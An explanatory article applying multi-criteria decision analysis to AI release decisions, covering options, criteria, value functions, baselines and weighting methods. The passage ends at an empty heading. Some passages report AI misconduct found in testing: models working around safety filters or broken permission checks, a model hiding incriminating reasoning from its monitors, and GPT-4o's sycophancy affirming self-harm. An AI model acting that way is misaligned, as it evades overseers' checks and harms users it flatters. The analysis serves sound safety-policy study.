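# Multi-criteria decision analysis for AI model release decisions

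## What a release decision involves and how multi-criteria analysis frames it

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for choosing between options when the relevant considerations conflict. It belongs to operational research, the mathematical study of how organisations decide, and public bodies use it for decisions such as where to route a road or which water-quality projects to select. Releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model involves the same kind of choice. After training a model, a developer must decide who may use it, for which purposes and with what safeguards. Wider access brings more benefit and more chances of misuse, and tests give only a rough estimate of each.

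### The evidence and the people who weigh it

Developers of the most capable models publish much of their evidence in a system card, a long report released at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, is a typical example. It starts with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The card then covers tests of safeguards, in which in-house and outside testers attacked the filters that block help with cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical one. Alignment tests check for harmful or unauthorised behaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic caught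 the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use. The card ends with useful capabilities in software engineering, science, health care and office work.

Such results do not combine into an overall judgement by themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released broadly that September, reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Astra was also harder to monitor, because it was less likely to put incriminating information into the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company labels "Critical". Whether Astra was safer on balance depends on how much each of these changes matters,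 which no test measures.

Some results are also too weak to rely on. Anthropic classed its test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive because the model seemed to have reached the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people. Benefits are also hard to compare with safety results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists work from prerelease testing, including solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours. Nobody has a common scale for comparing such achievements with a percentage point of resistance to jailbreaks. Yet developers still have to trade usefulness against safety. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless requests in exchange for a wider safety margin.

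The developer's own senior staff usually make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's policy, under which the testing team reports worrying results to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of several written policies that developers have imposed on themselves, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. Outsiders also have some influence. Anthropic considers external testers' findings in its launch decisions, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

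### More than two answers

Researchers have described release as a range of options rather than a yes-or-no choice. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Solaiman's scale runs from a fully closed model, through staged release and access over the developer's own servers, to a model that anyone can download and finally to full openness. The developer gives up some control at each step. Shevlane's "structured access" falls in the middle of the scale. Users reach the model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, watch for abuse and withdraw permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds licences and usage policies that forbid certain applications legally rather than technically.

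Developers already vary how widely they release a model and with what safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven developers disclose the stages of their releases. Google may start with internal testing, then expand to trusted outsiders and a small part of its user base, and it may also phase in countries and languages. A developer can also release one model in two ways at once. Anthropic approved two combinations of safeguards and audience for the model underlying Fable and Mythos. Fable is available to everyone, with strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted individuals and organisations.

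After a "no-go" decision, a model may still be used inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate inside both companies over whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A "no-go" decision therefore covers at least two courses of action with quite different risks, storing the model and letting staff use it.

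The options a developer considers can affect its release decision. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, and that how people define the problem, including which options and consequences they consider, often determines the answer. A developer that compares full release only with no release may well reach a different conclusion from one that also considers vetted access.

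### Options, criteria and the performance table

MCDA makes that list explicit, and each course of action on it is an option. A criterion is one respect in which analysts judge the options, and it specifies which direction is better. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a fictional crisis-response centre, where handling more calls per hour is better and being farther from the nearest trunk road is worse. The performance table gives every option's score on every criterion.

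The guide recommends that scores rest on objective evidence or, failing that, on the judgement of subject experts, and that the people whose preferences will decide the matter not do the scoring. For an AI developer, this would mean that testers provide the scores and executives state how much each criterion matters. This division of labour is sensible, but Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that anyone can fully separate the two tasks, because people's values shape which facts they look for. A company that fears biological weapons most will have many tests for them and perhaps few for subtler harms.

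The table below sets out a small release decision. Every figure in it is an invention and describes no real model.

| Option | Benefit to users | Safety from misuse | Safety from misaligned behaviour | Evidence from monitored use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Limited release | 40 | 70 | 60 | 100 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Higher scores are better in every column. On each criterion, the best of the three options scores 100 and the worst scores 0, so full release's zero under "safety from misuse" means it is the least safe of the three, not that it has no safeguards. Limited release gives access only to vetted organisations. Hold means the model stays in storage and staff do not use it. Internal use would need its own row, with a lower score for safety from misaligned behaviour.

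The last column scores how much the developer learns by watching the model in use. The developer learns nothing from a stored model. Limited release scores highest because we assume the developer knows each user and can follow up on what it sees. That assumption is debatable. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that developers should have to deploy a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor, partly because public use would help them improve alignment. A reader who agrees with him would raise the score of 50 for full release.

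Before weighing the criteria, an analyst checks for dominated options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the developer also considered giving the same vetted organisations a version with weaker filters that was no more useful to them, with scores of 40, 50, 60 and 100. Limited release matches this version on three criteria and beats it on misuse, so there is no reason to pick the version with weaker filters. The three options in the table survive the check because each is best on at least one criterion, so the scores alone cannot rule any of them out. Full release beats the other two on benefit but loses to both on the two safety criteria. Limited release beats hold on benefit and evidence but loses to it on both safety criteria.

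Whether one option dominates another depends on which criteria the table includes. In the Government Analysis Function's example, two of the six sites are dominated, but the guide warns against eliminating them because the criteria exclude cost and a dominated site might be cheaper. Omitting criteria has more serious consequences for AI release decisions. Without the column for benefit to users, limited release dominates full release. If the evidence column is also removed, only the two safety criteria remain and hold dominates every other option, so a developer that compared its options on risk alone would never release a model.

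### Choosing, ranking or sorting

A filled-in table can be used for choice, ranking or sorting. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) takes this distinction from the French operational researcher Bernard Roy. A student who wants the best of several university offers has a choice problem, and an examiner who puts applicants in order from first to last has a ranking problem. Sorting means placing each option in a predefined class, such as "good" or "bad" for a set of cars, by comparing it with fixed standards. Other options don't affect the result, so a car that meets the standard for "good" remains good when a better one arrives, though it may lose first place in a choice or a ranking.

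A release decision appears to be a sorting problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle of risk management, in which an organisation compares the risk it has measured with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and measures again. It may release the product once the risk is acceptable. The cycle never compares one release plan with another. A developer that considers only risk can therefore still release a product, because it needs only an acceptable option, not the safest one.

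The objection to a fixed standard is that whoever set it already made a trade-off, often without explaining how. Fischhoff and colleagues held that no single number can express acceptable risk for a society, because what people should accept depends on the alternatives and on what they value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a related point: the key question in setting an acceptable level is how to weigh the possible harms against the benefits. The paper cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged, across industries and jurisdictions, from one in a million to one in 100 billion. So wide a range suggests that the standards do not depend on the danger alone, and few regulators appear to have reached their figure by systematic cost-benefit analysis.

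Sorting can also leave the decision unfinished. Suppose a developer required at least 50 on both safety criteria in the invented table. Full release fails, but limited release and hold both pass. The second step is then a choice between those two, based on benefit and evidence. The options are also not always mutually exclusive, as the joint release of Fable and Mythos shows. The British guide treats selecting several options at once as a separate kind of problem that needs further analysis.

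A release decision is therefore better described as sorting followed by a choice. Sorting is useful even if the threshold is partly arbitrary, because a company that sets its standard before the model exists has less room to bend it when a launch is near. This is a real worry, because employees with direct knowledge of unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Ranking matters least for the decision, although a second-best option is useful if a government or an outside tester objects to the first.

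### Risks judged one at a time

Current practice is incomplete even when treated as a sorting procedure. Ziosi and colleagues found that, under their safety frameworks, developers tend to decide whether each risk is acceptable separately, and that the rules for combining those decisions into a judgement on the whole model are "often absent or left implicit". Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting, but these too have so far covered only particular risks.

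Judging each risk separately can be misleading. If a rule accepts any hazard with less than a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, five independent hazards at 1% each would all pass. The chance of at least one incident would be nearly 5%, but the procedure includes no check of that combined figure. Real hazards are harder to assess because they can depend on one another. For example, a model that is good at evading monitors makes several other dangers harder to catch.

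Older branches of risk management have ways of combining risks. Ziosi and colleagues mention weighted sums, in which the analyst multiplies each risk by a figure for its importance and adds the results. They also describe the "globally at least equivalent" principle, which lets an organisation accept one risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. It is uncertain whether such methods carry over to AI. The harms include financial loss from cyberattacks, deaths from biological weapons, discrimination and the slow erosion of public trust, and some of these are much easier to quantify than others.

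Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Under the principle of global equivalence it need not, because a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. MCDA methods that allow this are called compensatory, and they can let a large benefit outweigh a poor safety score. Under the opposite rule, one unacceptable risk rules out the model, however well it does on everything else. In the invented table, full release scores 100 for benefit and has two zeros for safety, so it is a serious candidate only if compensation is allowed.

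## Turning evaluation results into criteria and scores

To weigh a benefit against a risk, a developer needs a score for each, but tests typically produce raw results, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused or the number of hacking puzzles it solved. Analysts have to choose which results belong in the performance table, work out how they relate to real harm or benefit, and decide how many points an improvement is worth.

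### Requirements for a set of criteria

In *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, Raiffa (1969) described a hierarchical procedure for listing the ways options differ. His 1976 book with Ralph Keeney became a standard source on the requirements for such a list. Criteria should be complete, non-redundant, measurable and preferentially independent, and all four requirements are hard to meet in release decisions.

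If the table has no column for a harm, that harm cannot count against any option. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic, or eager to agree with its users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some people, including self-harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts covering 24 domains of risk. Respondents estimated that, if current trends continue, the chance of catastrophe within five years is 10% or more in 18 of them. A table with a column for each domain would be too hard to read, so developers have to group harms, as the invented table does under "safety from misuse". However, a group's average can then hide a bad result on one harm.

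Redundant criteria give one consideration more weight than intended. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of how agencies assess drugs for rare diseases, describes a model with separate criteria for clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness, all of which reward a drug for working. An AI developer could make the same mistake with two alignment tests, one counting how often a model works around permission checks and the other counting flags for misaligned behaviour during coding. If both tests pick up a single tendency to push past limits, scoring them as separate criteria counts that tendency twice.

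Two tests can be correlated without double counting, since separate harms can rise together. A better check is to imagine two models with equal results on one test and ask whether it would still matter which did better on the other. If not, the developer should merge the columns. In doubtful cases, the developer can weight the whole group first and then divide that weight among its criteria. *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease* suggests this for three overlapping measures of prevention.

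IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that both defenders and attackers can use models to automate the search for software flaws. A defender patching a flaw and a criminal exploiting one are different consequences, so listing this skill under both benefit and risk isn't double counting. But the same test score shouldn't be used for both. With equal weights, every point added to benefit would be subtracted from safety, and the total would stay the same whatever the model could do. Release to vetted defenders would also look no better than release to everyone.

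Adding scores together is valid only if the importance of one criterion does not depend on how an option scores on another, a condition called preferential independence. *Incorporating MCDA into HTA* (Marsh, Thokala and colleagues, 2018) reports that many health assessments violate this condition by adding points for health gain to points for disease severity, although the value of a health gain plausibly depends on how ill the patient is. Refusal rates depend on capability in the same way, since a high refusal rate on questions about weapons is worth a great deal in a model that could help build one and almost nothing in a model that could not. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical warning sign is that the people consulted answer "it depends". Here a developer can avoid the problem by merging the refusal and capability results into one criterion, the risk that remains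 after safeguards.

Measurability is probably the hardest requirement. According to *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005), a good measure is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Deaths caused with a model's help would be a direct and understandable measure, but nobody can count them before release. A refusal rate is easy to collect, but it is a proxy, because an answered request causes harm only if the person who made it can act on the answer and does. A reassuring result is also weak evidence, because current tests cannot generally rule out a harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

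### From benchmark results to estimates of harm

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, in which they tried to link test results to harm by asking experts. They imagined a criminal group attacking a large American company and focused on one step, creating working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that, without AI, the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at that step. Cybersecurity experts then studied five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could reliably solve and estimated the group's chance of success with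 that model's help.

The estimate rose to 30–35% with the models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model able to solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misreading what they were asked. The experts worked in two groups, whose views diverged. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model this capable. The other thought that solving puzzles shows little because real malware development is messier. The groups disagreed about what solving puzzles is evidence of, so adding more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the question.

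Models have since moved towards the hard end of the scale. The Bank for International Settlements reports that Mythos passed 68.6% of expert-level hacking tasks in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. This means the pilot's experts disagreed most about the part of the scale that matters for a release in 2026.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine complete attacks. Each model has the same basic form:

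expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker must get through every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one, and small improvements compound. If an attack had five steps and AI raised the chance of passing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 3% to nearly 8%.

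The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a ransomware attack on a small firm, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their answers and estimated again. This scenario required 50 estimates per expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts.

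Expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The size of the increase depended heavily on who estimated it. In the scenario that both humans and the language model assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the starting data justified. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

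A critic commenting on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that experts would give better estimates if asked directly for the total damage, because a chain of narrow questions omits large effects, such as more people launching attacks when attacks are profitable. The SaferAI team replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree, but it had not yet compared the two approaches. The direct question may be enough for a performance table, which needs one figure per option, but a developer deciding which safeguard to strengthen needs the separate estimates.

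In similar work on biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

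Experts have also made the opposite error, overestimating how much language models help novices. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports median predictions of 27% for the group with language models and 12% for the group without. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate. The trial used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the danger of current ones, but it does show that experts can badly misjudge how well test scores predict practical performance.

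### The value function

A value function converts an estimate of harm or performance into points. Its shape expresses how strongly people prefer one level to another, so decision-makers should settle it rather than testers. In the Government Analysis Function's guide, the worst level of interest scores 0 and the best scores 100. The analyst then asks for the level at which the improvement from the worst is worth as much as the remaining improvement to the best, and that level scores 50. Repeating the question within each half gives the levels that score 25 and 75, and a curve through the points completes the function. In the guide's example of a crisis-response centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

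Suppose an old version of a model refused 90% of harmful requests and the new version refuses 99%. On a linear scale from 0% to 100%, the improvement is worth 9 points, the same as a rise from 40% to 49%. But going from 90% to 99% cuts failures tenfold, from 100 per thousand harmful requests to 10, while going from 40% to 49% cuts them only from 600 to 510.

Whether the tenfold fall should score more than 9 points depends on how failures cause harm. If every answered request did the same small damage, as with rude jokes, the straight line would be correct, because both improvements prevent 90 failures per thousand. But someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one answer and can ask again. The table compares the straight line with two alternatives. One gives equal points for each tenfold fall in failures, reaching 100 at one failure in 10,000. The other uses the chance, in percent,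 that none of ten separate attempts gets an answer.

| Refusal rate | Straight line | Equal points per tenfold fall | Ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| 49% | 49 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 25 | 35 |
| 99% | 99 | 50 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 75 | 99 |

Against the persistent attacker, raising the refusal rate from 90% to 99% is worth about 55 points, and raising it from 40% to 49% is worth almost nothing. A decision-maker with this attacker in mind would put the halfway point at about 93%. The scale based on tenfold falls also gives points for going from 90% to 99%, but it would give another 25 for going from 99.9% to 99.99%, when all ten attempts already fail 99% of the time. The ten-attempt scale is weak in another way, because it treats attempts as independent. A trick that works once will often work again, and a developer may ban a user after the third try.

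### Local and fixed scales

The invented release table uses local scales, which take their end points from the options being compared. Local scales are quick to set up, but the scores don't show how far apart the options are. Two options that fail on 1 and 2 harmful requests per thousand would score 100 and 0, and so would two that fail on 1 and 500. Adding an option can also move the end points and change the other options' scores, which is one cause of rank reversal.

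A fixed scale takes its end points from outside the list of options. In nuclear regulation, a natural candidate is the US regulator's benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes. AI has no agreed counterpart, so a developer has to choose end points and defend them. Sorting depends on these fixed end points. A pass mark of 50 on the invented table would have a stable meaning only if the scales were fixed, because the safest of three dangerous options still scores 100 on a local scale.

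A test's maximum score is often a bad end point for a scale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos looked similar on several benchmarks because both were close to the top score. Harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws. A scale that ended at the earlier benchmarks' maximum would have given the two models nearly the same danger score.

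### Choosing a baseline

A risk score also depends on whether the analyst counts all the risk in the world or only the part a release adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median estimate of yearly epidemic risk rises from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It falls back to 0.4% if AI companies also protect their models against jailbreaks and the law makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The developer controls only one of those safeguards, so its residual risk depends partly on legislators.

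The table below treats these medians as the effects of a single release and scores them on an invented fixed scale, with 100 points for no risk and 0 for a yearly risk of 1%.

| Situation | Total yearly risk | Score for total risk | Added risk | Score for added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0.30% | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.40% | 60 | 0.10% | 90 |
| Release without safeguards | 1.25% | −25 | 0.95% | 5 |

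The gaps between the rows are the same under both baselines, so the baseline doesn't affect a choice between options on a straight-line scale. It can decide the outcome when options are sorted into pass or fail. With a pass mark of 80, release with safeguards passes on added risk but fails on total risk. Holding the model back also fails on total risk, because epidemics have other causes, so a standard for total risk may be impossible for any developer to meet alone.

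Marginal risk counts only what a release adds to the risk from existing models. Using it avoids that problem, but the scores can miss how small increases add up. If ten releases each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, each would score 90 while the total rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. Comparing every release with a baseline fixed in time prevents this. OpenAI has defined one of its biological and chemical thresholds by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so later models from rivals do not lower the measured risk.

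### Measuring benefits

Most safety frameworks don't require an estimate of benefit, because a dangerous capability triggers safeguards regardless of who benefits from the model. Risk research often leaves benefits out too. SaferAI's cyber risk models hold defences constant, partly because attackers and defenders adopt AI at different speeds, so an AI model that helped defenders more than attackers would still appear to increase risk. Benefits are also spread over many users and uses, and a developer with a sales forecast may see little need for another measure. But sales are a poor measure of benefit, because they exclude people who benefit without paying and include customers who merely switched from a rival.

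Benefits and risks can be scored side by side, as health agencies do. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* illustrates this with three treatments. In software, Amazon Web Services' *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises developers to set thresholds for both benefits and harms and to record how they traded one against the other.

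The multiplication used for attacks also works for benefits. If limited release saves 10,000 security engineers 100 hours each a year, and an hour is worth $80, the benefit is $80 million a year. Controlled trials could measure the hours saved. Active Site's trial already provides this kind of evidence. Growing cells and assembling DNA are ordinary laboratory skills, so the finding that 2025 models gave beginners no measurable help with the full set of tasks also applies to beginners doing legitimate work.

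Putting a monetary value on the result is harder. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. A different value per death would change how much benefit is needed to offset the risk. Analysts can ask people what they would pay for a benefit, but Marsh and colleagues warn that the answers mean little unless the question specifies exactly how large the benefit is.

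Benefits need a baseline as much as risks do. If the engineers could get three quarters of the saving from a rival's model, the release adds only $20 million. Subtracting what rivals already offer from the risks but not from the benefits biases the analysis towards release.

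## Weighted sums and the meaning of weights

The simplest way to turn a performance table into a decision is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Most applications of MCDA work this way, according to *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA/MCDM)*, a guide from 1000minds, which sells decision software. Finding weights that match what people value is much harder than doing the arithmetic, and mistakes in the weights can change the decision.

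### The additive formula

For an option a and n criteria, the overall value is

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. For the invented release decision, suppose they are 0.45 for benefit to users, 0.30 for safety from misuse, 0.15 for safety from misaligned behaviour and 0.10 for evidence from monitored use. Each cell below is a score times its weight.

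| Option | Benefit | Misuse | Misaligned behaviour | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 45 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Limited release | 18 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 58 |
| Hold | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |

Limited release has the highest total, although it scores highest on only one criterion, evidence. The Government Analysis Function warns that only the differences between such totals have meaning, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary. Limited release's 8-point lead over full release therefore does not make it "16% better".

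The formula fits a person's preferences only under certain conditions. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that an additive function for three or more criteria exists if and only if every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest, the condition introduced earlier. Under this condition, someone who would give up 10 points of benefit for 15 points of safety from misuse must accept that exchange whether the evidence score is 0 or 100.

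The evidence column probably violates this condition. Watching a model in use is worth more if the model might misbehave, so how much benefit a developer would give up for better evidence depends on the safety scores. One fix is to drop the column and count what the developer would learn as a reduction in expected harm.

Smith and Dyer add a condition that many analysts overlook, difference independence, which requires an improvement on one criterion to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Their example is a person who values a life as its quality, times the square root of its length, times a term for consumption. This person's trade-offs are preferentially independent, since taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But the sum that represents this person's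 choices uses the logarithm of quality, which puts the halfway point at about 0.45. An analyst who builds a weighted sum on the answer 0.6 may therefore rank options wrongly.

Misuse has the same structure, since the earlier formula for expected losses is also a product. Better filters prevent more harm when more people have access, so separate columns for filters and access would give misleading totals.

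Some economists reject comparing improvements, because calling one "bigger" than another does not correspond to any choice a person makes. Smith instead proposed asking what people would pay for each improvement. Dyer replied that the usual way of doing this makes the same independence assumptions and also treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, and Smith agreed.

### Weights as exchange rates

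If benefit has a weight of 0.45 and misuse has a weight of 0.30, moving from the bottom to the top of the benefit scale is worth 1.5 times as much as moving from the bottom to the top of the misuse scale. This ratio applies to those two particular ranges and does not mean that helping users matters more than preventing misuse.

Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* compares setting such rates to measuring length. In its example, a consultant choosing an office would accept five more minutes of commuting if another 8% of his clients lived nearby. Those two intervals have the same "length" in his preferences, so he can use one as a ruler for the other.

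If the range of a scale changes, its weight has to change too. Suppose the developer redefines 100 on the benefit scale as twice the benefit of full release. The benefit scores for full release, limited release and hold become 50, 20 and 0, and with the old weights their totals become 27.5, 49 and 45. Hold now ranks above full release, although neither the model nor anyone's values have changed. Doubling the benefit weight relative to the others restores the original order, and the benefit weight becomes 0.62 once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

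British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight. Likewise, a developer whose release options hardly differ in biological risk should give that risk a low weight when comparing them.

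Asking people how "important" each criterion is does not solve the problem. In *Judgments of importance revisited*, Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019) had people compare criteria for choosing an apartment and then choose between apartments. People's judgements of a criterion's importance matched its weight alone less well than they matched its weight multiplied by how much the apartments varied on that criterion. An analyst who uses these judgements as weights may therefore be using numbers that already include this variation.

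### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the analyst asks about the ranges directly. For the release decision, the steps are as follows.

1. The analyst describes an imaginary option at the bottom of every scale. It is as useless as a stored model, as dangerous as full release, and teaches the developer nothing.
2. The decision-makers say which one criterion they would raise to the top of its scale first. Suppose they choose benefit. That swing gets a rating of 100.
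3. They rate the other swings against it. Suppose they give 67 to misuse, 33 to misaligned behaviour and 22 to evidence.
4. The analyst divides each rating by their sum, 222, which gives weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

The analyst should then tell the decision-makers what their answers imply. Here the two safety weights add up to 0.45, the same as the benefit weight, so the decision-makers have valued giving everyone the model exactly as much as avoiding all the danger of doing so. Full release beats hold only because of the 5 points it gets for evidence. If this surprises them, they should revise their ratings. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) reports that people in studies of health preferences did not seriously object to resolving inconsistencies of this kind, and that the results of different methods agreed better afterwards.

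The starting number also influences the answers, because people who start from 100 tend to adjust too little and give minor criteria too much weight. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, compared swing weighting with two other methods among students choosing a means of transport. The best-worst method, in which people compare every criterion with both the most and the least important one, produced lower weights for minor criteria and higher weights for major ones. Rezaei and colleagues consider the best-worst method less biased, but this wider spread is only indirect evidence because the students' true weights are unknown.

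Different methods can produce different weights even when people find the questions easy. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024), a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, reports that weights from swing weighting differed significantly from weights inferred from choices between options. A developer should therefore treat a weight of 0.45 as a rough estimate.

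### Pairwise comparisons in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. For each pair, people choose a number from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance of one over the other. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so four criteria require only six comparisons.

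| | Benefit | Misuse | Misaligned behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Misuse | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

These invented answers don't quite fit together. Benefit counts twice as much as misuse, and misuse twice as much as misaligned behaviour, so benefit should count four times as much as misaligned behaviour, but the table has 3. AHP settles such conflicts with the principal eigenvector. If A is the table and w the list of weights, the analyst looks for the w that satisfies

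Aw = λw

for the largest possible number λ. One way to find it is to start with equal weights, multiply them by the table, rescale the result to add up to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing. The answers above give 0.467, 0.277, 0.160 and 0.095. Limited release still wins, with 57 points against 52 for full release and 44 for hold.

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of criteria, n. Here n is 4 and λ is 4.031. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or about 0.010. The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index of randomly filled tables of the same size. That average is about 0.90 for four criteria, so the ratio is about 0.01. Saaty's rule of thumb accepts ratios up to 0.10. If the decision-makers had rated evidence four times as important as benefit and kept their other answers, the ratio would have been about 0.55, and the analyst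 would have asked them to reconsider.

A low ratio shows that the answers agree with one another, but people can be consistent about "importance" without thinking about ranges. An analyst can avoid this by asking them to compare swings. The scale also stops at 9, so someone who thinks one swing matters 100 times as much as another has to answer 9. Long lists are a burden too, since the 24 risk domains in the expert survey described earlier would require 276 comparisons. Analysts often score the options by pairwise comparison as well, which can cause rank reversal.

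### Insensitivity to the range of a scale

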